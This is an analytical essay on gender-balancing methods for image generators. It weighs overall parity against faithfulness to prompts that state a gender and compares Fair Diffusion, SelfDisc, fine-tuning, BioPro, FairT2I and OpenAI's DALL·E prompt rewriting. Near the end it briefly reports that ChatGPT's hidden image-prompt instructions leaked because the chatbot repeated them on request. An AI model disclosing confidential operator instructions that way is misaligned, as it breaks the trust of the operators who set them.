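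Real requests may not be. Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, analysed 1.8 million prompts that early users of Stable Diffusion typed on the chat platform Discord. Among prompts with words for only one gender, 67.8% described women. The data don't reveal e, because prompts without a gender word include landscapes and spaceships as well as people. If e were 0.4, overall parity would require 38% women on neutral prompts, and if e were 0.6, it would require 23%. That second figure is almost exactly the 24% that *Newer Is Not Fairer* found for occupations across four generations of Stable Diffusion. With that many explicit requests, a generator with a heavy skew towards men would look balanced overall, because users' requests for women would hide it. (Early Discord users were probably young and keen on technology, so the 67.8% may not hold elsewhere.)

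Calculating parity separately for each occupation doesn't solve the problem. Prompt writers may, like caption writers, mention gender mainly when it is unexpected. Suppose 30% of requests for nurses state a gender, and 80% of those ask for a man. Parity across all nurse images would then require neutral prompts such as "a photo of a nurse" to produce 63% women, which would push them towards the stereotype.

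The best argument for overall parity is that viewers see the pictures but not the prompts. If the gender mix in pictures of an occupation shapes beliefs about it, the mix that reaches viewers matters regardless of who chose it. But pictures from one service go to many separate audiences, so an even total doesn't ensure that any of them sees an even mix. Aiming for overall parity also means adjusting the results of neutral prompts to offset the genders other users asked for. A developer can publish the overall gender share without making it a target.

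Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, make a similar distinction between the fairness of a sequence of images and the "inherent fairness" of the generator, which they define only for prompts that give no hint of the gender. Their program enforces fairness by counting, for each group, how many more images may pass before that group has to appear. When a deadline approaches, the program adds an instruction to the user's prompt. Prompts that specify a gender pass through unchanged and don't affect the counters, so a run of requests for women can't offset a run of men on neutral prompts. The rule is weak, though, because with a deadline of 50 images it would accept 49 men for every woman.

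Researchers who measure discrimination between people face the same choice. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) separates absolute measures, which count every difference between groups, from conditional measures, which count only the difference that other characteristics don't explain. A conditional measure might compare only people with the same level of education. For image generators, the explaining characteristic is the gender in the prompt. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) argues that any rigorous definition has to name such characteristics, because a definition without them can be ambiguous. For example, "half of the images should show women" is ambiguous unless it specifies that the prompt is neutral.

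### Sorting mistakes

Suppose a system balances every prompt that it takes for neutral and leaves the rest alone. If it mistakes a share a of explicit prompts for neutral ones, about half of those will show the wrong gender. If it mistakes a share b of neutral prompts for explicit ones, those keep the generator's default share of women, d. With perfect balancing and no other errors:

- Explicit faithfulness = 1 − a ÷ 2
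- Share of women on neutral prompts = 0.5 + b × (d − 0.5)

If the system mistakes 10% of gendered prompts for neutral ones, and 10% of neutral prompts for gendered ones, the share of images that match a stated gender falls to 95%. For nurses, where the default is 99% women, the share of women in images from neutral prompts rises to 55%. Both shifts are about five percentage points, but the first is easier to notice. One in twenty users who state a gender gets a plainly wrong picture, while nobody who types a neutral prompt could detect the tilt from a few pictures. These figures assume that the mistakes are spread at random over requests. If the system misclassifies "a photo of a nurse" every time, that prompt gets no balancing.

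The definition of a neutral prompt can cause sorting mistakes. Cheng and colleagues formally define a prompt as non-neutral if the generator always produces the same gender for it. That works for "a photo of a female doctor", but Kim and colleagues found no women among 1,000 images of CEOs from Stable Diffusion 3. The definition would make "a photo of a CEO" non-neutral on that model, so the rule would not apply to the prompts with the worst stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues avoid this in their program by having a separate language model check the prompt. Prompts have to be sorted by their wording because the generator's output already contains the bias the rule is meant to correct.

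### Methods that treat all prompts alike

Some methods remove gender from the text embedding. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* warns that this can damage prompts that ask for a man or a woman. Its mathematics shows why. The method splits an embedding of length 1 into a part that lies along the gender direction, of size g, and a remainder, of size r. It then chooses how much of the gender part to keep, α, which creates two losses:

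- Gender left in = α
- Meaning lost = 1 − α × g − √(1 − α²) × r

Suppose g is 0.6 and r is 0.8. Keeping the whole gender part (α = 0.6) loses no meaning but leaves all the gender in. Removing it (α = 0) gives a meaning loss of 0.2. The method minimizes the larger of the two losses, which here gives an α of about 0.13. No value of α brings both losses to zero, so there is a trade-off for any single prompt.

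But balance and faithfulness concern different prompts. The method is meant to remove the gender part of "a photo of a nurse", which comes from the stereotype. In "a photo of a male nurse", the gender part also contains the user's request. Applying the same compromise to both prompts would weaken the request along with the stereotype. A method that could choose α separately for each prompt would leave the explicit one at 0.6.

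Lin and colleagues tested whether such a choice helps in captioning, where the aim is to avoid guessing a gender that the photograph doesn't show. Their method removes gender information from the model's internal representation of a photograph, but a selection step exempts photographs with a strong gender signal. The table gives the percentage of captions by the model LLaVA-1.5 that contain gendered words.

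| Version | Gender unclear in photo | Gender clear in photo |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.22% | 80.27% |
| Gender removed from every photo | 20.29% | 61.92% |
| Gender removed only from selected photos | 23.01% | 68.74% |

Selection restored nearly seven points of legitimate gender words and lost fewer than three points on the unclear photographs. Captions for the clear photographs were still more than eleven points below those of the unmodified model.

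Because *FairFlow* (2026) steers the generator while it makes the image, by adding learned vectors to a few layers, an operator could skip this step for prompts that specify a gender. A method that retrains the generator's weights can't be turned off for individual prompts, but its developers could include prompts that specify a gender in the training so that the model keeps following them.

### Definitions from image reconstruction

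The most precise work on how such requirements can clash comes from image reconstruction, in which a program turns a blurred photograph into a sharp one. A program called PULSE became notorious when it turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man. In response, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, proposed several definitions of fair reconstruction, including these:

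- Representation demographic parity: the program keeps people in their own group equally often for every group. P(output in group i | original in group i) is the same for all i.
- Proportional representation: each group has the same share of the outputs as of the originals. P(output in group i) = P(original in group i).
- Conditional proportional representation: the shares also match for every blurred photograph y taken separately. P(output in group i | y) = P(original in group i | y).

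The program often can't meet the first two definitions at once. Suppose it is given 100 blurred photographs, 80 of men and 20 of women, and gets the gender right for the same share α of each group. It will produce 80α images of men from the photographs of men and 20(1 − α) from the photographs of women, or 20 + 60α in total. That equals 80 only if α is 1, so the program can't have both equal accuracy and the right totals unless it makes no mistakes. Jalal and colleagues prove this for any number of groups, provided one group is a majority and the blurred photographs don't always distinguish it from the others.

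In their experiments with 125 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, each reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 cats into dogs and only 10 dogs into cats. An alternative called posterior sampling turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats. Those mistakes nearly cancelled out, leaving 114 cats in the output, but the error rate was 56% for cats and 12% for dogs.

Posterior sampling picks at random from the sharp images that could have produced the blurred one, choosing more likely images more often. In theory it satisfies conditional proportional representation, and Jalal and colleagues prove that no other method does so for every way of dividing people into groups. A program that always chose the most likely group would do worse. Given a blurred picture twice as likely to show a dog as a cat, it would draw a dog every time, much as a generator that always picked the more likely gender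 would draw only male CEOs.

### From blurred photographs to prompts

The conditional definition can be carried over to prompts in three steps:

1. Replace the blurred photograph with the prompt, and the groups with women and men. The share of women in the output must now equal the share of women among the people who fit the prompt.
2. Apply this to "a photo of a male nurse". Everyone who fits the prompt is a man, so the generator must draw a man every time.
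3. Apply it to "a photo of a nurse". If the population is nurses in the United States, about 88% of the people who fit are women, so the generator must draw women 88% of the time.

The definition therefore guarantees faithfulness to explicit prompts without a separate rule, but it ties neutral prompts to population shares and not to equal ones. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that representing groups in proportion to their size conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention. They suggest giving the groups different weights. With weights w for women and m for men, a population share p of women becomes:

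adjusted share = (w × p) ÷ (w × p + m × (1 − p))

For nurses, weights of 0.12 for women and 0.88 for men change the share of women from 88% to 50%. Other occupations need other weights. But p is 1 for "a female nurse" and 0 for "a male nurse", and the formula leaves both values unchanged for any positive weights. A developer can therefore shift the gender balance for neutral prompts to any target without affecting prompts that specify a gender.

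The analogy fails because a neutral prompt like "a photo of a nurse" doesn't refer to a particular person, so neither gender is an error. A reconstruction of a blurred photograph of Obama can be wrong because the photograph shows a particular man. The probability that the nurse is "really" a woman has no value until someone chooses a population, such as nurses in one country, nurses worldwide or nurses in the training images. Choosing a population amounts to choosing a target share, so the definition doesn't determine which target is right.

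For the same reason, the impossibility result doesn't limit a balance rule. It would apply only if users of neutral prompts had an unstated gender in mind. Suppose 80 of 100 such users pictured a man and 20 pictured a woman. An even split of images would satisfy half of each group, which is representation demographic parity. An 80 to 20 split would match the totals but satisfy 80% of those who pictured a man and only 20% of those who pictured a woman. Unlike the person in a blurred photograph, these users can specify the gender by adding a word to the prompt.

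*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a balance rule for neutral prompts. It extends the definitions to generators that respond to any kind of input, including text, and adds a requirement of equal shares only for inputs that contain no information about the group. However, its score averages the shares over all such inputs before comparing them with an equal split, so opposite stereotypes would cancel out, as they do in a pooled parity gap.

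### The trouble with a single score

Researchers often want a single number to rank methods by. The table below shows Fu and colleagues' balance score for three invented generators. A score of 1 means an even split.

| Generator | Neutral prompts | Balance score | Explicit faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender words | 50 to 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Follows every explicit prompt | 75 to 25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
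| Partly succeeds at both | 62.5 to 37.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The generator that ignores gender words has the same average score as the one that never overrides a request. Multiplying the two scores would separate the third generator from the others, but any formula that treats the scores alike would leave the first two tied. Unequal weights would break the tie, but someone would have to decide how many requests for male nurses a generator may get wrong in exchange for an improvement in balance, and readers couldn't see that decision in the final number.

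This happens with real results too. For captioning, Lin and colleagues measure the percentage of gendered captions on unclear photographs and the percentage points lost on clear ones. Their combined score is the square root of the sum of the two squares, and lower is better. Instructing LLaVA-1.5 not to assume a gender gave 21.83% on unclear photographs and a loss of 18.44 points on clear ones, for a score of 28.58. A cautious setting of Lin and colleagues' own method gave 28.44% and 6.18 points, for a score of 29.10. The scores are almost equal, although the instruction removed about three times as many legitimate gender words. For image generation, they report skew and wrong genders separately, which makes such a difference visible.

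A combined score is still useful for tuning a method, since an automatic search needs a single quantity to improve. Readers can compare two methods without it when one is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If each method is better on a different measure, readers need both numbers to choose between them.

A score's name can also mislead. *FairFlow* reports fairness and "fidelity", but its fidelity measures cover how well the image matches the text and how good it looks. If the prompt is "a photo of a male nurse", a good picture of a woman in scrubs could score well on both despite showing the wrong gender. Checking whether the generator followed the requested gender requires counting genders in images from prompts that specify one.

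Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly against judging generative models by a single score, because an apparent improvement may mean only that the harm has moved elsewhere. In their test of a language model, stories used stereotyped words often enough to be flagged for all four demographic groups, while personnel memos were flagged for none. They also want researchers to report refusals. If an image service refused 20 of 100 requests for a male nurse and drew a man for the other 80, its explicit faithfulness would be 100% if the refusals were left out and 80% if they were counted as failures.

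An explicit faithfulness score can hide a failure even when it is reported on its own. Gaintseva and colleagues found that prompts for men were harder to preserve than prompts for women on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A generator that followed every request for a woman but only 80% of requests for a man would score 90% on a test with equal numbers of each, so faithfulness should also be reported separately for each gender.

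## How balancing methods change a gender the user asked for

When the prompt doesn't specify a gender, Fair Diffusion raises the share of women in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images of doctors from 8% to 50%, an even balance. But when the prompt specifies "a male doctor", only 46% of the images show a man. Kim and colleagues reported both figures in a 2025 CVPR paper that tested the same balancing method on neutral and explicit prompts.

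### One test for both kinds of prompt

The test covers eight occupations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws CEOs, doctors, pilots and technicians mostly as men, and fashion designers, librarians, teachers and nurses mostly as women. For each occupation and method, Kim and colleagues generated 1,000 images from a neutral prompt such as "A photo of a doctor". They also generated 300 images from "A photo of a female doctor" and 300 from "A photo of a male doctor". They used CLIP to label the gender of the person in each image.

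They also ran the explicit prompts through the unmodified model, which generated the stated gender in 99% to 100% of images for every prompt except "a male teacher" (96%). The balancing methods therefore caused nearly all the wrong genders in the results below. With 300 images per prompt, the margin of error is at most about six percentage points.

Gaintseva and colleagues reused the test in July 2026 to evaluate EquiSteer. Their figures for the older methods are identical to the 2025 figures, so the second paper repeats them and doesn't independently confirm them. Both groups were also comparing rival methods with their own.

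### Four methods and how each could cause an override

Fair Diffusion adds an extra push to the ordinary guidance at each denoising step. In simplified form:

extra push = ± s × (direction for "female person" − direction for "male person")

Here s is the strength of the push, and a coin toss decides the sign for each image. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) state in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, an earlier version of the Fair Diffusion paper, that they applied the push regardless of what the model would have drawn without it.

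They suggest using a lookup table to decide which prompts get the push. If the table lists "firefighter", the program applies the push to any prompt containing that word. This includes "a male firefighter", so unless the table also checks for gender words, half of those images get pushed towards a woman. Kim and colleagues seem to have used the method without a table, because it also altered pictures from captions that mention no people, including one that showed a giraffe with human-like features. A table would have prevented this, but it would not have stopped the push on "a male doctor".

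SelfDisc, short for "self-discovering" latent directions, also relies on chance. It learns one vector for each gender and adds one of them to the activity in the bottleneck, the narrowest layer of the denoising network. Kim and colleagues picked the vector at random for each image. The choice doesn't depend on the prompt, so about half of the images of "a male doctor" get the female vector.

Unified Concept Editing changes the model once, before anyone uses it. It rewrites weights in the cross-attention layers so that occupations on a list are less strongly tied to one gender. Every later prompt passes through these weights, including prompts that state a gender, so an edit that changes the model's response to "nurse" may also change its response to "male nurse".

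The last method retrains part of the model. In Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, each round of training works roughly like this:

1. The model generates a batch of images from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person".
2. A classifier estimates the probability that each face is a woman's.
3. The program assigns each image a gender so that the batch fits the target share with as little change as possible.
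4. It penalises images that don't show their assigned gender. Other penalties discourage unrealistic faces and unnecessary differences from the original model's picture.
5. It adjusts a small set of extra weights in the text encoder to reduce the penalties.

Suppose four pictures of doctors have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 of showing a woman, and the target is two women. The cheapest solution is to keep the fourth as a woman and turn the third into one. (The real program averages over random draws from the target distribution, so it doesn't insist on exactly two.)

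The occupational prompts used for this training state no gender, so the training neither rewards the model for keeping "a male doctor" male nor steers it away from the request. Fair Diffusion and SelfDisc do steer about half of the images away from the requested gender.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

The table combines the neutral and explicit results, averaged over the eight occupations. The column for women in neutral images comes from pooling all the occupations.

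| Method | Average parity gap, neutral | Women in all neutral images | Correct when asked for a woman | Correct when asked for a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.403 | 47% | 100% | 99% |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.167 | 66% | 91% | 47% |
| SelfDisc | 0.244 | 69% | 100% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.264 | 46% | 98% | 95% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.400 | 48% | 99% | 87% |

Fair Diffusion has the smallest parity gap of the four methods, but it is by far the worst at following requests for men, doing so slightly less often than the 50% expected by chance.

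Fine-tuning is the best compromise here. It removed about a third of the gap and still followed most explicit prompts, although "a male teacher" dropped to 86% and "a male pilot" to 89%. Shen and colleagues, who developed the method, found a much larger improvement on neutral prompts. They report the difference between the shares of women and men, which is twice the parity gap. Halving their figures gives a fall in the parity gap from 0.335 to 0.115 over 50 occupations not used in training. Their test prompts were worded like the training prompts, which might explain part of the difference between the two results.

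SelfDisc's average gap is misleading because the method drew more women in all eight occupations, including nurses, where the unmodified model already drew 99% women. It raised the share of women among doctors from 8% to 50%, but also among teachers, from 78% to 92%. The average gap improved because half of the occupations started with too few women.

The results for Unified Concept Editing are the least reliable. It left the neutral gap almost unchanged, yet "a male nurse" produced a man only 54% of the time, so on these figures the method makes images less faithful to the prompt with almost no gain in balance. But this may not have been a fair test, because Kim and colleagues retrained the method without the eight test occupations, so they tested whether an edit made for other jobs carries over to these. Their version also badly damaged the model in general, lowering the score for how well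 images match ordinary captions from 26.4 to 18.1. In Shen and colleagues' tests, which used different prompts, the method hardly affected how well images matched the text, though it also did little for balance.

A table of results for five other prompt wordings may also contain a labelling error. For Unified Concept Editing, it lists women as 3% of nurses and 89% of CEOs, whereas the main test found more than 99% of nurses and 3% of CEOs were women. The figures would roughly agree if that column listed men instead.

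### Asking for a man when the method is on

The averages for Fair Diffusion hide how little the word "male" achieves in some occupations.

| Occupation | Women, neutral, unmodified | Women, neutral, Fair Diffusion | Men for "a male …" | Women for "a female …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 3% | 45% | 64% | 95% |
| Doctor | 8% | 50% | 46% | 89% |
| Pilot | 15% | 74% | 29% | 87% |
| Technician | 1% | 55% | 39% | 85% |
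| Fashion designer | 92% | 67% | 54% | 91% |
| Librarian | 81% | 70% | 55% | 93% |
| Teacher | 78% | 80% | 50% | 97% |
| Nurse | 99% | 84% | 40% | 90% |

For the four occupations that the unmodified model draws mostly as men, Fair Diffusion produces about 44% men whether the prompt is neutral or includes the word "male". Adding "female" instead raises the share of women from 56% to 89%. For the other four occupations, adding "male" doubles the share of men from 25% to 50%, but the user still gets the wrong gender half the time.

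Stereotypes don't explain which requests fail. "A male pilot" fails more often than "a male nurse", even though the unmodified model draws most pilots as men and strongly associates nurses with women.

### Why requests for men suffer more

With Fair Diffusion, the prompt "a male pilot" produced a man in only 29% of images. That is lower than if the method pushed each image toward a gender chosen by coin toss. Half of those pushes would agree with the prompt, so at least half of the images would show the stated gender, even if every push succeeded.

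Out of 100 images of "a male pilot", about 50 get a push towards a man. Only 29 of the 100 show men, so at least 21 of those 50 show women, even though both the prompt and the push specified a man. With the neutral prompt, 74 of 100 images show women, so at least 24 of them must come from the half pushed towards men. Women therefore make up at least 48% of that half, compared with 15% of images made without any push.

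So for pilots, the push that should favour men produces more women. SelfDisc's male vector seems to fail in a similar way for teachers. Only 8% of its neutral images of teachers show men, so at most about 16% of those made with the male vector can show men, compared with 22% when the model gets no vector.

This suggests that both methods shift Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards women, beyond the effect of the coin flip. The pooled figures are consistent with this. Fair Diffusion and SelfDisc drew 66% and 69% women on neutral prompts, and they did the most harm to requests for men. Fine-tuning drew 46% women and did little harm to either kind of request.

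Stable Diffusion 2 provides a useful comparison, because Kim and colleagues ran Fair Diffusion on it with the same settings.

| Fair Diffusion on | Average parity gap, neutral | Women in all neutral images | Correct when asked for a woman | Correct when asked for a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.167 | 66% | 91% | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.175 | 50% | 73% | 77% |

On the newer model, the general lean towards women disappears, and so does the special harm to requests for men. Requests for women now fail about as often. "A female doctor" produces a woman in only 57% of images and "a female technician" in 58%, where the unmodified model manages 99% and 97%. Averaged over both genders, Fair Diffusion follows 69% of explicit prompts on the older model and 75% on the newer one. The damage is similar in size but falls on different users. (The figures for librarians and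 teachers on Stable Diffusion 2 are identical, possibly through a copying error, but leaving one of them out would change little.)

It is not known why the methods lean towards women on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the text encoder may be one reason. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* found that neutral text embeddings leaned towards masculine ones much more in version 1.4 than in version 2.0. If "a person" is already close to "a man", a step towards "male" has little effect, while a step towards "female" has a large one. This would fit both rows of the table, but two models are far too few to establish it.

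Two other experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also found that requests for men were easier to override. When Kim and colleagues added a gender direction to every position of the text embedding, the model drew mostly women even if the prompt said "male". Gaintseva and colleagues tried EquiSteer without the check that exempts explicit prompts. It then followed about 98% of requests for women and 88% of requests for men. Adding a step that erases existing gender signals reduced the neutral gap from 0.165 to 0.095, but it also lowered those rates to about 89% and 73%. (The conversion assumes that the requested gender stayed in the majority, because the paper gives only distances from one half.)

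CLIP's labels could also contribute to the difference. Kim and colleagues observed that many of Fair Diffusion's figures combined female and male features, such as breasts and a moustache. If CLIP usually labelled such figures as women, requests for men would appear to fail more often than they did, though many users who asked for a male doctor would still be dissatisfied with a mixture. Forty people counted genders in the images from gender-neutral prompts and found an average gap of 0.153 for Fair Diffusion, close to CLIP's 0.167, but they didn't judge the images from prompts that specified a gender.

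### BioPro and the FLUX models

A more recent test had much better results. Lin and colleagues compared six balancing methods, including their own BioPro, on two models from the FLUX family. When the prompt specified a gender, no method produced the wrong one in more than 0.2% of images.

BioPro changes the text embedding. To find the part that encodes gender, the researchers took pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as "a photo of a male person who works as a doctor" and the same prompt with "female". Subtracting one embedding from the other removes what the two have in common. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, then finds the few directions along which these differences are largest, and a matrix P⊥ removes those directions from any embedding.

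On its own, this hardly helps. It lowered the average skew of FLUX.1-dev only from 93.2% to 92.1%, because a model that receives less information about gender can still fall back on its own tendencies. BioPro therefore adds a calibration step. For an occupation that comes out mostly female, it looks for the matrix P that minimises:

‖P − P⊥‖² + λ × ‖P × Z_f − Z_m‖²

Z_f and Z_m hold the embeddings of prompts for women and men. The first term keeps P close to the matrix that removes gender, and the second pulls the embeddings for women towards those for men. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly, without any training:

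P = (P⊥ + λ × Z_m × Z_fᵀ) × (I + λ × Z_f × Z_fᵀ)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and ᵀ marks a transpose. A second matrix does the reverse for occupations that come out mostly male.

Lin and colleagues found so few errors in image generation without the selection step BioPro uses to protect clear cases in captioning that they left it out. The second term would seem to make errors likely on prompts such as "a woman who works as a nurse", because it favors a matrix that turns prompts about women into prompts about men.

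The test used ten occupations, five stereotypically male and five stereotypically female, with 100 images per prompt. The prompts had the form "a photo of a person who works as a teacher", with "a man" or "a woman" replacing "a person" in the versions that specified a gender. BLIP-2 classified the gender of the person in each image.

| Method | Skew, FLUX.1-dev | Wrong gender | Skew, FLUX.1-schnell | Wrong gender |
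|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 93.2% | 0 | 98.5% | 0 |
| SFID | 93.8% | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Prompt-Projection | 92.3% | 0 | 98.7% | 0 |
| BendVLM | 88.6% | 0 | 93.4% | 0.1% |
| ForcePrompt | 87.2% | 0 | 89.1% | 0 |
| FairImagen | 72.5% | 0 | 64.6% | 0 |
| BioPro | 67.8% | 0.2% | 60.4% | 0.2% |

With ten occupations and two genders, each model produced 2,000 images from prompts that specified a gender, so 0.2% is about four images. Lin and colleagues remark that errors appeared only with the two methods that succeeded in balancing, BendVLM and BioPro. Their table doesn't quite support this, because FairImagen balanced the images far better than BendVLM and made no errors.

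### Do newer models resist overrides?

Error rates on FLUX may be low because newer models follow gender words so closely that balancing can't override them, or because the balancing was too weak to change the requested gender.

Weak balancing probably explains why SFID, Prompt-Projection, BendVLM and ForcePrompt rarely, if ever, changed a gender the user asked for. They left the skew at 87% or more, and a method that barely changes images for neutral prompts is unlikely to change the gender in images for explicit ones. Weak balancing doesn't explain BioPro's low error rate, because BioPro reduced the skew to 67.8%. That corresponds to a parity gap of 0.178, almost the same as Fair Diffusion's 0.167 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On FLUX.1-schnell, BioPro's gap was only 0.104. BioPro got 0.2% of explicit prompts wrong, compared with 31% for Fair Diffusion, for a similar improvement on neutral prompts.

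But these results don't show that the newer model caused the difference, because the two tests shared no balancing method and also used different occupations, wordings and labellers. The wording could matter because "a man who works as a nurse" makes "man" the main noun, while "a male nurse" adds an adjective to a stereotyped noun.

The way a method reaches balance might matter more. Suppose each image gets a score made up of a number set by the prompt plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1, and a positive score produces a woman. If "a doctor" has the number −1.4, the model draws 8% women. If "a male doctor" has −3, it almost always draws a man. There are at least two ways to get 50% women for "a doctor":

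- Add 1.4 to every score. The number for "a doctor" becomes 0, so chance decides the gender. "A male doctor" moves to −1.6 and still produces a man about 95% of the time.
- Toss a coin and add or subtract 4. "A doctor" now follows the coin almost every time. But "a male doctor" moves to +1 in half of the cases, and overall it produces a man only 58% of the time.

The coin needs a large push because it has to overcome the stereotype in individual images, while the fixed shift only has to cancel the average lean. BioPro resembles the fixed shift, and Fair Diffusion and SelfDisc resemble the coin. This is a toy model that nobody has fitted to these generators, but it shows how two methods could achieve the same balance with very different numbers of overrides. It is also consistent with the other explanation, because if a newer model put "a male doctor" at −6 instead of −3, even the coin would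 rarely override the requested gender.

One result suggests that even a newer generator can stop following gender words if a balancing method pushes against them strongly enough. Gaintseva and colleagues gradually loosened EquiSteer's check for explicit prompts on SANA, a generator from the same period as FLUX. Unmodified SANA gets every one of these prompts right, but at the loosest setting it drew a man for 56% of requests for men and a woman for 59% of requests for women. Those rates are close to what we would expect if a random choice of gender overrode the prompt nearly every time.

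FLUX could still be more resistant to overrides than SANA. A test could run a coin-toss method such as Fair Diffusion on FLUX and BioPro on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the same prompts and labeller for both. If the coin-toss method caused few overrides on FLUX, the model would be the reason.

### Prompts and systems outside these tests

All the explicit prompts in these tests are short and put the gender word right beside the occupation or in front of it, which is probably the easiest case for a balancing method to respect. A method that fails on these prompts has a serious flaw, but passing doesn't guarantee much about how it handles the prompts people actually write.

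In a long prompt, the gender may be only one word out of forty. Gaintseva and colleagues tested longer prompts, such as one about someone working late at night in a "dramatic atmosphere", but only without a stated gender. Shen and colleagues tested gender balance on prompts with varied styles and settings, and Kim and colleagues tried five other wordings. None of these tests shows whether a balancing method would keep the technician male when a long description of a workshop includes "a male technician".

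Balancing methods can also overlook a gender specified by a pronoun. The gender is as clear in "a doctor checking her notes" as in "a female doctor", but it comes after the occupation and in a different grammatical role. A lookup table containing only "male" and "female" would miss it, and a method that edits the text embedding may work differently for "her" than for "woman".

When a prompt asks for both a man and a woman, such as "a male nurse talking to a female doctor", a method that pushes the whole picture toward one gender always works against one of the two requests. With a single person, it does so only half the time. Shen and colleagues counted every face in pictures of two or three people and found that fine-tuning reduced the imbalance, from 0.43 to 0.18 on their scale for pairs. But their prompts asked for several people in the same occupation and didn't specify their gender.

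The tests also cover only models that researchers can run and modify themselves. Outsiders can count how often a commercial image service produces a woman when asked for "a male nurse", but usually only the company can turn the balancing off and compare the results. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell whether the balancing overrode the request or the underlying model made an ordinary mistake.

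## Applying the rule only when the prompt leaves gender open

A balance rule that acts on every prompt, as Fair Diffusion does, overrides many requests for a stated gender. To prevent this, a language model can read the prompt and add a gender only where the user gave none, or a program can look for signs of a stated gender inside the image generator. Another option is to apply the rule weakly enough that a gender stated in the prompt still determines the result, so the system doesn't need to detect whether the prompt states one.

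### Rewriting the prompt

OpenAI has used the first approach since at least July 2022, when it announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* a change to how the generator handles prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". A company spokesperson told New Scientist that the system adds a race and a gender to these prompts "with weights based on the world's population" (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts*, 2022). About half of the world's population is female, so for gender this is nearly the same as an even split in every occupation.

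The added words sometimes ended up in the pictures. Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". The system had probably added those words to the end of the prompt, where the image generator drew them as the text on the sign.

According to OpenAI, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This figure doesn't measure how often the system added "female" to a prompt that already asked for a man.

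For DALL·E 3, the company gave the rewriting to its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a process with these steps:

1. The user asks ChatGPT for a picture.
2. ChatGPT expands the request into a detailed prompt, following written instructions from OpenAI.
3. If the request leaves the people in the picture unspecified, ChatGPT adds descriptions of them and varies those descriptions from one picture to the next.
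4. DALL·E 3 draws the picture from the new prompt.

OpenAI introduced the variation because most of the people in images from an early trial looked white, young and female. Other researchers found a male skew in images of occupations, but the two findings are compatible because the trial covered whatever its users typed, and many of them may have asked for women. OpenAI acknowledges that the resulting mix may not match the population of any particular culture or region.

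Some of ChatGPT's instructions became public because the chatbot would repeat them on request. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports a rule that images of people, especially in areas such as professions, should have gender and race "specified and in an unbiased way". In the OpenAI forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a user quotes an instruction to state each person's descent and gender. The thread also includes a user's interpretation that this applies only when the prompt doesn't define them, which is not company policy but matches the system card.

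A language model has an advantage over a list of gender words because it can identify the doctor in "a doctor checking her notes" as a woman, but it may rewrite too much. In one of OpenAI's examples, a picture of tiny potato kings in a potato palace gained a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among its citizens. In another, the word "Japanese" in a description of an elderly man in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him as well as the man.

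OpenAI also tested how closely different versions of the rewriting matched its ideal. Better instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second round of rewriting by a specially trained language model raised it to 77.1, but the company launched DALL·E 3 without that round, partly because it would have slowed the service. The scores combine several tasks and are meaningful only relative to each other, so they can't be used to calculate how often the rewriting overrode a user's prompt.

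Newer systems may not need a separate step to rewrite prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into GPT-4o, the same model that reads the user's request. A balance rule in such a system could in principle act without producing a rewritten prompt, which would make it harder for users to tell whether the gender in an image came from the rule or from a stereotype.

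### Listing what the prompt leaves open

FairT2I, Sakurai and Sato's method, makes the decision about each prompt explicit. Its starting point is a formula that treats a generator's pictures as a mixture:

P(image | prompt) = sum over genders z of P(image | z, prompt) × P(z | prompt)

P(z | prompt) is the probability that an image generated from a given prompt shows gender z. For "a photo of a doctor", unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows a woman about 8% of the time, and a balance rule raises that to 50%. For "a photo of a male doctor", the probability of a man should already be 100%, and the rule should not change it.

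The method carries this out in four steps:

1. A language model lists the details that the picture will need but the prompt doesn't mention, along with the possible values of each, such as "male", "female" and "non-binary" for gender.
2. The language model drops any detail that has only one possible value. For "a male doctor", gender should disappear from the list at this point.
3. The program picks one of the remaining values at random.
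4. It adds that value to the end of the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary".

The list is the weak point because a language model can present a stereotype as a fact. DeepSeek-V3 listed only one gender for 35 occupations ("male" for 21 and "female" for 14), so those occupations get no balancing.

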